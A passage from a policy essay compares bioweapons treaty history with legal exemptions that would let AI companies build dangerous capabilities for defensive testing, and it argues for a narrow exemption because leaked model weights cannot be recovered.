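A defensive label helped to hide the Soviet programme, but the Soviet Union would probably have cheated under any wording. The wording may affect AI companies more, because a company that wants to stay within the law has a strong reason to look for the most permissive reading of it. The secret American projects, which agency lawyers approved one by one, are a closer parallel to such a company than the Soviet programme is.

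There is little evidence that defensive research in biology provokes rivals. Provocation could matter more in AI, where companies follow each other's releases closely and can respond within months, but this inference rests on how the industry competes rather than on the weapons record.

The harm from an exemption that is too broad is harder to undo than the harm from one that is too narrow. If a narrow exemption delays useful tests, a legislature can widen it or hire more reviewers, although some defenders will have lost time they needed. But if a company creates a dangerous model under a broad exemption and someone copies the weights, tightening the law will not recover the copies. This favours starting with a narrow exemption for creating dangerous capabilities, provided that reviewers work quickly and defenders have generous access to existing models.
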